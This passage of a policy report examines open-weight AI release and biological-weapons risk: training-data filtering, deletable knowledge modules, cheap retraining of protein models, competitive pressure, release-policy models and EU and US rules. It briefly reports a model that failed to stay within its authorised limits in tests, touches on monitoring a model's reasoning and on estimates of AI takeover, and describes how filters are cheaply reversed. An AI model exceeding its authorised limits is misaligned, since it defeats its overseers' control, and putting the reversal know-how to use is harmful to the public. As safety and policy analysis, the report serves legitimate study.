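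O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little in such cases, because a person who can find the passage can also read it. That is fair for a single fact in one paper, but less convincing when someone gives a model two hundred papers and asks how the findings fit together, which is closer to the help an expert would want. A model with web browsing can also retrieve the text on its own, as the altered gpt-oss did.

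A model might also work out what the filter removed by reasoning from the general biology left in its training data. This is a conjecture that the experiments described here do not test. The Deep Ignorance models had not been trained to act as assistants, or to reason in long chains as leading models now are. Rathi and Radford raise a related possibility, that sufficiently capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents that slip through a filter or from a few examples supplied by the user. They think such a model would have to reason at length in writing, which would give a monitoring system more chances to notice, though this would help only the developer of a closed model.

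The conjecture is particularly important for novel agents. No document describes an agent that does not exist yet, so a filter can only remove the knowledge a designer would build on. Much of that knowledge is ordinary biology that a developer would want to keep.

### Larger models and stronger methods

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, because the models they could train were too weak to show dangerous abilities. They removed individual words and phrases from the training text, which let them keep the harmless parts of each document. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, then predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models.

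These results measure how little dangerous knowledge a model contains when its developer publishes it, but an attacker cares more about how quickly further training can supply what is missing. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how much medical text a filtered model needed to be trained on before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered one. They also combined filtering with suppression, adjusting the model at regular intervals during pretraining to make it worse at predicting medical documents.

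| Model size (parameters) | Medical text needed after filtering alone (tokens) | Medical text needed after filtering and suppression (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million |

With filtering alone, the largest model needed no more text to catch up than the smallest, although it had nine times as many parameters. Filtering therefore does not necessarily become harder to undo as models grow. Suppression did much better, and its advantage increased with model size, reaching about twenty times the figure for filtering alone. Even so, two million tokens is only about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining text. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the retraining well past that point, the suppressed model did about as well on medical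 questions as a model trained on text that had gone through word-level filtering.

All these figures are far below the 300 million tokens in Deep Ignorance, probably because the models were smaller and the researchers measured recovery differently. A developer cannot apply a figure from one of these studies directly to its own model, which may also be much larger than those tested. Meta's Muse Spark Open, for example, has more than a hundred times as many parameters as the Deep Ignorance models.

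### Modules that a developer can delete

Filtering produces a single model with fixed abilities. A developer that wanted one version with advanced virology for vetted laboratories and another without it for everyone else would have to pay for two training runs. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) proposed a way to get both versions from a single run. Most of the team work at AE Studio, a technology company, and two work at Anthropic.

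Their method adds a small module to each layer of the network for every hazardous subject. The output of a layer is then

output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

where x is the layer's input and each m is 1 if the module is in use and 0 if it is not. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, while the shared core learns from them only some of the time (about half the time in the main experiment). Specialist knowledge therefore collects mostly in the module, and the developer can delete the module after training.

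The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Since each module can be kept or deleted, one training run gave sixteen versions of the model. Deleting a module removed the corresponding ability about as well as filtering did, without noticeable damage to the model's other abilities. Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the results were close to those of filtering at every size.

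The modules had a clear advantage when half of the training documents had no label marking them as hazardous or safe. With ordinary filtering, the model still learned the removed subjects about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 85% as much computing. With modules, the figure was 60%, apparently because the modules absorbed similar unlabelled text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the approach, reports a similar advantage when some labels are wrong. Labels in real collections contain many errors, so this may be the method's most useful property.

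Roland and colleagues suggest that developers could delete the hazardous modules before they publish a model's weights. Developers would have to delete the modules rather than just switch them off, because anyone with the file could switch them back on. The method could also help a company like OpenAI, whose biology model shares its weights with its main model. If the hazardous modules were removable, the company could keep the full model for managed access and publish a version without them.

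The evidence for this is still thin. The simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens of text on each removed subject, and Roland and colleagues expect that someone with much more text or computing power could recover part of the ability. They also do not know whether the later training that turns a model into an assistant would weaken the separation. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary. The company has not used the method in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. It adds that some hazardous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

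In his July post for Anthropic on open weights, Amodei cited this research as a potentially promising way to make open models safer. But the method won't affect public releases until an open developer adopts it.

### What open developers have disclosed

By the time Deep Ignorance was published, several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how, how much, or how they checked the result. Such a claim is almost no evidence that a model is safe to publish, since it could describe anything from a short list of banned websites to the removal of most of virology.

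Selecting training data carefully does not necessarily reduce biological risk, as Reflection's Beam illustrates. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection pretrained the model on 23.8 trillion tokens selected for quality and took particular care to preserve valuable scientific text. Such selection could easily favour the papers that a biological filter would remove. Whatever Reflection removed from the training data, Beam's high score on laboratory work with dangerous pathogens shows that the model still learned about the subject.

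A developer relying on filtering to keep its promise would need better evidence than a description of its training data. It could test the filtered model with worst-case fine-tuning, the method OpenAI used on gpt-oss, and report how much of the dangerous ability it could restore by retraining the model, by supplying it with documents, and by doing both. If the model still stayed well below the danger threshold, the developer would have a reasonable argument for releasing it under OpenAI's rule for High models or Meta's 2026 framework.

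Such a developer would also accept a commercial cost. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, removing medical knowledge also made the models somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine among those they had tried to keep. A model with no knowledge of virology would be less useful to hospitals and vaccine researchers, and would do worse on some of the scientific tests whose scores developers advertise.

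### Models of proteins and genomes

Specialised biology models learn from protein or DNA sequences much as language models learn from text. Scientists use them to predict how a mutation will change a protein, and some of the models can propose sequences that have never existed in nature. Those models are especially relevant to novel agents because they are built to produce something new, while a general language model mainly repeats and combines what people have written about biology. Maiwald and colleagues warn that misuse could help someone design new hazardous pathogens. Developers usually publish the weights of specialised biology models. The models are also far smaller than leading language models, so other people can train and modify them more easily.

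The developers of three well-known models have limited them in different ways:

- The team behind Evo 2, a genome model whose development the American non-profit Arc Institute led, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes people, animals and plants.
- EvolutionaryScale, the company that developed the protein model ESM3, left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for its open version. Its researchers reported that the model became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but hardly any worse with other proteins.
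- Google DeepMind restricted who could have the weights of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and the molecules they interact with. It published the code in November 2024 but gives the weights only to academic researchers who apply for them and agree not to use them commercially.

Google DeepMind can turn down an applicant, unlike the developer of a freely downloadable model, but it has no technical way to recall a copy once it has approved someone. The ban on commercial use also protects Google's own drug development business, so it is not purely a safety measure. None of these decisions by itself commits a developer to treat its next model the same way.

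### Whether the excluded abilities return

Maiwald and colleagues, who include researchers at UK AISI and SecureBio, tested how long this kind of filtering lasts. They built their own versions of ESM-2, an older family of protein models from Meta, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some on the full collection of proteins and others on collections without viral proteins.

The filter worked at first. Unfiltered models became much better at predicting the effects of mutations as they grew from the smallest size to the largest. Models trained without viral proteins achieved 99% of that improvement for non-viral proteins but only 36% for viral ones. Most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, though, and filtering made almost no difference for some other families.

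Further training on the excluded proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Their estimate doesn't include the cost of finding the data, but most of the relevant protein data are already public. An attacker would therefore face less of the difficulty in finding data that O'Brien and colleagues hoped would protect language models.

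The evidence on Evo 2 supports the same conclusion but is less complete. Maiwald and colleagues cite an earlier study by Black and colleagues, which found that further training on excluded viral genomes improved some of the model's dual-use abilities. Nobody has trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so no one can tell whether the further training fully reversed the filter's effects.

These studies measure how well a model predicts the properties of viral sequences, not how much it would help someone cause harm. Maiwald and colleagues know of no test that translates a model's prediction scores into its potential for harm. They also trained only one model of each kind and size, in a family that is relatively poor at viral proteins to begin with. They still considered their results sensitive enough to withhold the models' weights, the excluded data and the retraining code.

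They conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the data. One of their results favours controlling the data, because the models became good at a family of viruses only if they had trained on that family, and did not readily generalise from other families. Restricting new data on the most dangerous viruses might therefore limit future models, although it would not affect data that people have already copied.

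### Whether safety frameworks cover these models

The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each apply only to the company's own models, so they do not cover Evo 2 or ESM3. Whether each would cover a specialised model from the same company depends on the framework's wording.

If read literally, OpenAI's Critical level for novel agents and Google DeepMind's threshold for expected harm could both cover a protein or genome model. Anthropic's CB-2 fits such a model poorly because it requires help at every stage from design to deployment, and a design tool helps only with design. OpenAI's rating of GPT-Rosalind does not settle how the company would treat a separate sequence model, because GPT-Rosalind-6 is a version of its general language model.

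Small specialised models also fall far below the amount of training at which Meta's 2026 framework applies automatically. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token, which for the largest model in Maiwald and colleagues' study gives

6 × (3 × 10⁹ parameters) × (3.15 × 10¹¹ tokens) ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹ operations

or about one eighteen-thousandth of Meta's threshold of 10²⁶. Meta could also bring a model into scope by comparing it with one it has already found to be dangerous, but it is unclear how anyone would compare a protein model with a chatbot. Meta could therefore publish a small design model without assessing it under the framework, even if an expert would find it more useful for creating a novel agent than a language model hundreds of times its size.

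## Whether the promises hold under competition

A developer that withholds a model's weights loses users and influence, and loses more if a rival publishes a comparable model. Some developers have accepted such losses for safety, but only with closed models or for a delay of weeks or months. No developer appears to have publicly cancelled the release of a general model's weights because of a biological test result. It is not yet clear whether no model has warranted cancellation or whether developers would publish even one that did.

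### What developers gain by publishing weights

Nobody pays to download an open model, so its developer has to benefit in other ways. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), an economic analysis of release decisions, lists several: an open model can attract companies that build products around it, become a technical standard, and reduce what a competitor can charge. The last effect suits a company like Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising and can afford to give away what its rivals sell. In 2024 Meta claimed that developers could run its open Llama 3.1 for about half the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and acknowledged that wide adoption would benefit Meta too. Open releases may also help a company recruit researchers who want others to study and build on their work.

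Closed developers also have commercial reasons to keep weights private. Doing so protects subscription income, data about how people use the model, and customers' dependence on the company. Commey points out that a developer gets these benefits whether or not withholding the weights gives anyone more time to prepare a defence. Anthropic's record of never publishing Claude's weights is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if publishing became more profitable.

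Commey describes a private developer's interests with a short formula:

developer's payoff = profit − (share of the harm it bears × total harm)

Suppose, using invented figures, that publishing a model's weights would add $500 million to a company's profit and cause an expected $10 billion of harm to other people. If the company expects to bear 1% of that harm, through lawsuits and lost business, publishing costs it $100 million, so it publishes. It would withhold the weights only if it expected to bear more than 5%. This calculation leaves out conscience, and many people who run AI companies do seem to worry about biological attacks. But a pandemic could cause damage worth far more than any company owns, so even a strict court could not make the developer bear all of it.

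Governments add to the pressure to publish. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open-weight models, and a Chinese government plan from the same month calls for cross-border open-source communities. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that Chinese models have become the world's default for open weights, partly because American companies publish theirs irregularly. American labs want antitrust protection so that they can cooperate against theft and other security threats, and the institute proposes giving it to labs that commit to publishing capable models on a predictable schedule, once the models pass independent risk evaluations.

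An independent evaluation before release would be a stronger check than any that Meta, OpenAI or Reflection now accepts. But developers would have a reason to avoid one, because a developer whose model failed would miss a release that customers expected and might put its legal protection at risk.

### Kimi K3 and the cost of holding back

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, offered it through its own service that day, and published the weights eleven days later. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that K3 alarmed Silicon Valley because it came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Moonshot conceded that K3 still trailed the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News.

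Once a model's weights are public, any company with enough servers can sell access to it, and competition among these companies pushes the price toward the cost of the computing. A developer that keeps a promise to hold back a similar model for another six months has to compete with that price while other companies build their products on the public one. Holding the model back also protects the public less, because an attacker can use the public one instead.

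Moonshot published K3's weights, but the model is hard to run. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised AI chips. A lone attacker would probably have to rent the machines or use a company that hosts the model, and that company might notice the misuse. This obstacle will shrink as developers make smaller models more capable.

Before K3 appeared, American officials repeatedly considered restricting Chinese open models. PPC Land, a trade publication, summarises reports that the options included putting Chinese developers on a trade blacklist and making American companies that host their models liable for security breaches. Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped each attempt.

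### The letter of July 2026

On 24 July, three days before Moonshot published K3's weights, Nvidia and Microsoft led a group of companies in a letter asking American policymakers to support open-weight models. Fortune (2026) reported that the group presented such models as essential to American technological leadership. The first version had 25 signatories. More than 70 companies and organisations had signed within days, and more than 270 by 3 August.

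Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which reproduces the letter, argues that open weights make AI cheaper, strengthen competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. It concedes that open weights "carry real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of a published model and altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. In response, it argues that cybersecurity defenders need models as capable as those their attackers use.

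The letter never mentions biology. This is a serious omission, because the argument about defenders is weakest there, and Amodei chose biology as his example when he replied three days later. The signatories also want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That could work in cybersecurity, where companies can learn from small attacks before a larger one, but in biology the first demonstrated harm might be an epidemic, and by then a great many people could have the model.

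The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that the three most prominent companies initially missing from the letter, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had the most to gain from restrictions. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not. The signatories ask the government to leave companies free to publish weights, but they do not commit to publishing any particular model, so they could withhold a dangerous one without contradicting the letter.

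David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Amodei admitted on Anthropic's site that a ban on Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition, but denied that this was his goal. Commercial motives are just as hard to rule out among opponents of restrictions. Nvidia, which sells chips to almost everyone, would gain if open models went unrestricted, even if they were dangerous.

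In October, Microsoft and Nvidia published joint guidance for companies that run open models. It goes further than the letter, stating that the original provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once other organisations hold the weights, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). The guidance makes companies responsible for the safety of the copies they run, which is sensible for a bank or a hospital, but an attacker who runs a private copy will not follow it.

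Many employees of the leading companies also consider competition a safety problem. On 28 July, 1,324 of them, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing the automated development of AI. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, attributes their concern to intense competitive pressure and to progress that AI itself accelerates. The request is about the pace of development, not what companies should do with weights. Still, the signatories would have had less reason to ask for help if they had trusted their employers to slow down unilaterally.

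### What developers have done under pressure

OpenAI has twice delayed publishing weights for safety reasons. In 2019 it released GPT-2 in stages and published the largest version 264 days after announcing the model. In July 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company was postponing the release of what became gpt-oss to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He set no new date, and OpenAI published the weights less than four weeks later.

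The second delay hurt OpenAI's competitive position, because Moonshot and Alibaba released strong open models in the meantime. It may also have helped OpenAI commercially, since engineers can use extra weeks to improve a model, and the new competitors made it easier to argue that gpt-oss would add little risk. But OpenAI did run and publish unusually thorough tests. The case is good evidence that OpenAI would delay releasing weights to test them. Because the test results allowed publication, the case doesn't show whether OpenAI would cancel a release after a bad result.

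Anthropic's pause pledge is the clearest example of competition weakening a promise. Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the replacement policy, according to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change has little direct bearing on weights, because Anthropic publishes none and its current policy still requires protections that publishing them would break. But it shows that a company that expected to keep a promise can drop it before having to choose between the promise and its market position.

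Meta's decisions bear more directly on weights. The company may have kept the first Muse Spark closed out of caution, since it had rated the model as probably high-risk before safeguards, but it may equally have wanted to protect a new product. Competition is the more likely reason Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, which Zuckerberg presented as an answer to Chinese developers. Meta's rule change is more worrying, because the company relaxed its default for high-risk models in the same year that one of its own models probably reached that level.

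In September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The decision is probably the best evidence that a leading developer will accept a commercial loss for safety. However, OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra. It also had commercial reasons to hold back the new model, because a closed model that exceeds its instructions is a bad product and could expose its developer to lawsuits. With open weights, safety and commercial interest may conflict, because much of the harm from altered copies would fall on people who are not the developer's customers.

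These cases are a small selection, and a systematic audit found a worse record. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on public evidence that they had kept promises made in 2023 and 2024. On average, the companies earned a little over half the available marks. For the promise to protect unreleased weights from theft, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. The audit counted only what companies had disclosed, so a company could guard its weights well and still get no marks. A promise not to publish weights would be easier to check, because everyone can see when a developer publishes a model, but it would be hard to find out whether the model was dangerous enough for the promise to apply.

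### Whom withholding delays

A promise to withhold a model's weights delays access to the model. Commey considers how this delay affects defenders, sophisticated attackers who seek a substitute for the withheld model, and opportunistic attackers who mostly use whatever is freely available. A substitute might be a stolen copy, a model trained on another model's answers, or a model openly released by a rival.

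Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance of finding a substitute. If that rate is λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the probability of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Publishing the weights gives everyone the model immediately, so the capability that publication has added for a group by time t is

added capability = q × e^(−λt)

where q is the model's usefulness to that group. In Commey's illustration, defenders wait 1.43 years on average and sophisticated attackers 1.05 years. After one year, there is about a 50% chance that defenders would still lack a substitute and a 39% chance that the attackers would. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing it adds more to the defenders' capability. Opportunistic attackers gain almost the whole of q, since they would hardly have found a substitute by themselves.

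Commey scores each release policy by subtracting its harms from its benefits, giving less weight to later years, and then subtracting a one-off penalty for irreversible losses. The table shows the scores for the illustration and for 2,048 other combinations of assumptions. Higher scores (closer to zero) are better.

| Policy | Score in the illustration | Combinations in which it came first |
|---|---|---|
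| Selected defenders first, then open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards, immediately | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The percentages measure how often a policy came first across combinations of assumptions, not the probability that the policy is right. They depend heavily on the range of assumptions. Controlled access came first in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones.

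A simpler version of the analysis gives a tipping point. Let θ be the net loss from publishing if attackers could never find a substitute, divided by the harm sophisticated attackers would do with the model. Let ρ be the discount rate, which Commey sets at 0.35 a year. If θ is between 0 and 1, publishing is better once the attackers' rate of finding substitutes exceeds

λ* = ρθ ÷ (1 − θ)

If the other effects of publishing combined offset half of that harm, θ is 0.5, and publishing is better if attackers would take less than about 2.9 years, on average, to find a substitute. If those effects offset only a fifth of the harm, θ is 0.8, and the average time to find a substitute has to be under about nine months for publishing to be better. If opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses are severe enough, there is no tipping point, and controlled access is better however quickly attackers find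 substitutes.

Commey acknowledges that all the inputs are invented, and the real cases come mostly from cybersecurity. The answer would probably be different for biology. Commey assumes that defenders selected for early access need about five months on average to turn it into protection, which gives them a 72% chance of finishing before attackers find a substitute or the developer publishes. If they needed two years, which is more realistic for a vaccine, the same formula would give them a 32% chance. The analysis also favours openness when thousands of scattered defenders each protect something different, as software maintainers do. Fewer organisations develop vaccines and diagnostic tests, so a developer could reach a larger share of them through managed access.

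Commey also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. But when Moonshot publishes a model, both can download it on the same day. The analysis therefore fits theft and secret copying better than competition between open developers, and it leaves out the possibility that one company's release will lead another to publish.

The case for withholding is stronger for novel agents. If no one else has a model that can replace the necessary specialists, attackers cannot find a substitute, and λ is close to zero. Publishing would then give sophisticated attackers almost the full benefit of the model. The advantage of withholding would last only until another developer published an equivalent model.

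### Greenblatt's estimate for models that help amateurs

Greenblatt, who tentatively supported the release of gpt-oss, has also estimated the general effect of open models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, roughly Anthropic's CB-1 level. He expects such models to cause about 100,000 more deaths a year than if nobody published one and closed models had good safeguards.

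Most of these deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt says killed around 30 million people. He thinks that open models at this level would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would add only 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points or the inclusion of some much deadlier pandemics. Greenblatt allows for extreme outcomes, and for the possibility that one well-publicised attack would inspire others. He calls the estimate very uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many competent people want to carry out such an attack.

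He values the yearly loss at between $100 billion and $1 trillion and doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights are that large. He still thinks publishing such models is probably better overall, because outside researchers could use them to study how to keep AI under control and the public would learn sooner what AI can do. He puts the chance that AI systems take control from humans at roughly 30%, and the expected share of humanity that AI will kill, mostly through such a takeover, at perhaps 20%. In a world of eight billion people, that is 1.6 billion expected deaths. Open models would offset a year of deaths from biological agents if they cut this total by one part in 16,000.

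The argument therefore depends mostly on how likely a takeover is and on whether open models help prevent one. For someone who expects AI to kill a hundredth as many people, the reduction would have to be a hundred times larger, about one part in 160. Commey's analysis does not explicitly include the benefit of helping to prevent a takeover, and Greenblatt pays little attention to quicker access for defenders, the benefit that matters most to Commey. A reader could accept either argument for openness and reject the other.

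One objection to Greenblatt's view is that safety researchers had made little use of the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones, such as those with 8 or 32 billion parameters. If so, developers could publish small models, leave virology out of their training data and preserve most of the research benefit. Greenblatt answered that researchers would probably move to larger models as their tools improved, but he accepted a substantial chance that further open releases would barely matter. He also thinks the case for openness would be much weaker if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

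Greenblatt does not campaign for publishing these models, because the deaths are likely and the benefits uncertain. He thinks people should press companies to keep their existing safety policies, or at least to defend any weakening in public and be honest about the downsides. His support for openness also has a limit. He expects the risks to be much higher, and open weights to be more plainly harmful, once models can significantly speed up research on biological weapons, which would include work on novel agents.

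Two later developments could change Greenblatt's estimate. The United States has imposed new rules on orders for synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security News Wire, and he had said that much better screening could reduce the risk. SecureBio and RAND have examined transcripts from a 2025 laboratory trial in which AI models failed to help novices. They found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so a lack of unwritten know-how was not the only obstacle. Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes, which makes the trial's result less reassuring.

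### Ten developers with the same promise

Suppose ten developers can each build a model that could help create a novel biological agent, and each has a 90% chance of keeping a promise to withhold its weights. These numbers are invented. If the developers decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. To reduce that to 10%, each developer would need about a 99% chance of keeping its promise.

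Ten developers may be too low an estimate. The ATOM Project, an American initiative for open models, counted about twenty Chinese labs releasing high-quality open models in late 2025 and a similar number of American ones. With forty developers, the chance that all keep the promise would fall to about 1.5%. That forecast is too pessimistic because many of these labs publish only small models, and few could be among the first to build a dangerous one.

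The developers' decisions may also be linked, because all of them may face the same pressure. Suppose calm conditions and intense competition are equally likely, and each developer is 98% reliable in the first case and 82% reliable in the second. Each developer's average reliability is still 90%, but the chance that all ten withhold the weights rises to 48%, because failures tend to occur together. Under intense competition, that chance is only 14%.

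One developer's release can also change what the others do. Suppose the ten decide one after another. Until someone publishes, each has a 90% chance of withholding its weights, but afterwards each has only a 50% chance. The chance that all ten withhold is still 35%, because the odds change only after the first release. But once one developer publishes, many more of the rest are likely to follow than if their odds had stayed at 90%.

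| How the decisions are connected | Chance that all ten withhold | Average number that publish |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 35% | 1.0 |
| Shared pressure | 48% | 1.0 |
| One release weakens the remaining promises | 35% | 2.4 |

Later releases matter less than the first if all the models are equally dangerous, but they matter more if the later models are stronger, cheaper to run or less likely to refuse. Of these differences, a lower refusal rate is probably the most realistic for companies whose policies let them relax their safeguards after a competitor's release.

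### Published forecasts

No one appears to have published a numerical forecast of whether a developer will release the weights of a model that could help create novel biological agents. The closest is a remark by Greenblatt, who thinks it somewhat unlikely that large AI companies or governments would want to keep releasing weights once models can significantly speed up weapons research. But he adds that they might underestimate what a model can do, and that a company could still have an economic reason to publish, such as making a rival's product less valuable.

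The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, makes nine predictions about the first major biological, chemical or cyber attack that uses AI. Stephen Casper, one of its authors, told the Harvard Gazette (*Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, 2026) that his team counts an attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars in damage. He expects the attack to involve an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. This prediction is plausible but fairly safe, because it excludes only closed models with good safeguards. It also doesn't address whether the developer would have known that the model was dangerous when it published the weights.

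## What governments require before weights are published

The European Union, the United States and China do not normally require developers to get permission before publishing a model's weights. The EU has the strongest powers, because it can fine a company for releasing a model with unacceptable risks and order the model off the market. California can fine large developers that break their own safety frameworks. The US federal government reviews some powerful models by agreement but reportedly exempts American open-weight ones. China now makes developers register certain releases but plans to license open ones almost automatically.

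### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of weaker open models can skip some of the paperwork, but developers of models with systemic risk have the same duties whether or not they publish the weights. They must test their models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. These duties also apply to companies outside the EU that make such models available there, and the European Commission counts an upload to a public website as making a model available.

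A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission should therefore know about most large models in advance, but the developer doesn't have to wait for an answer before releasing a model.

The EU's threshold covers more open models than the American ones. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the largest Chinese training runs so far took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is twice the EU's threshold but a fifth of California's threshold of 10²⁶.

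Specialised biology models fall far below both thresholds, as well as below the one in Meta's framework. A model that handles only proteins is also hardly general-purpose. The Act's systemic-risk rules therefore probably don't apply to some of the tools an expert might find most useful for designing a novel agent.

### The Code of Practice

The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with the Act. A company that signs the safety chapter must always examine four risks, one of which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has to define levels of risk, decide which it will accept, and release a model only if the risks are acceptable. It also reports its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office around the time of release. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Code emphasises safeguards and documentation before release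 because developers can hardly monitor open models afterwards.

A regulator can thus hold a signatory to its published threshold, but the company still writes that threshold. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, sets a biological risk level for models that significantly improve a non-expert's chances of making or using a weapon able to kill more than 100 people. The template's imaginary developer promises not to publish the weights of a model at that level. METR points out that the Code prescribes neither the level nor the measures attached to it, so a real signatory could leave the promise out.

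The template also shows how the Code might lead companies to define a threshold for expert help. Signatories must define at least one risk level above what their models can already do. A company whose models already help novices needs a higher level, and METR suggests one for models that raise experts' abilities to those of leading state weapons programmes. The company could define the level differently, such as by the number of deaths, without mentioning novel agents.

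Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the leading Chinese developers were not on the first list. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act, but has to find its own way to show that it does. Meta's refusal matters because Meta has since published one of the largest American open models.

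The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, though models on the market before August 2025 have another year to comply. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would not remove copies of open weights that people had already downloaded.

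### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, often called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, and publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

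The law treats expert-level help with a biological weapon as a catastrophic risk if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, whether the agent is known or novel. It excludes information that is already public in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore can't use the exclusion just because a competitor's model gives the same answers, which makes the law stricter on this point than several companies' own comparisons.

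SB 53 binds a company to the promises in its framework but doesn't require any particular promise. A company whose framework forbids publishing the weights of a dangerous model would break the law by publishing them, but if the framework only requires managers to consider the risk, the company could publish once they had done so. A company can also amend its framework and has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could loosen a rule and publish the weights before disclosing the change.

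New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators first passed, in June 2025, would have limited the publication of weights by forbidding the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law instead follows California in requiring large developers to publish a framework and report incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has taken the same general approach.

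The revenue limit exempts start-ups from most of these requirements. It probably also exempts some of the developers most likely to publish weights, since a young company can raise enough money to train a powerful model long before it earns $500 million a year.

### Federal reviews and the exemption for open weights

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up voluntary cooperation between the government and AI companies on releasing frontier models. Two months later, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that American companies' open-weight models were exempt from the resulting review. The White House had no plans to publish the review's rules, so outsiders couldn't check the exemption's limits.

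If the report is right, the exemption covers the models for which an early review would be most useful, since no one can recall them once their weights are published. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees with the industry that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but argues that developers of open and closed models alike should have to reduce significant and foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

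In September 2026, six companies, including Meta and OpenAI, signed a White House accord in which they agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so an auditor who objected to a release would have no legal power to prevent it.

Some proposals would go much further. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would bar developers from deploying the most advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Like the tests that Anthropic and the Manhattan Institute have proposed, the programme would help only if officials could block the release of a model that failed.

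### The American debate over Chinese models

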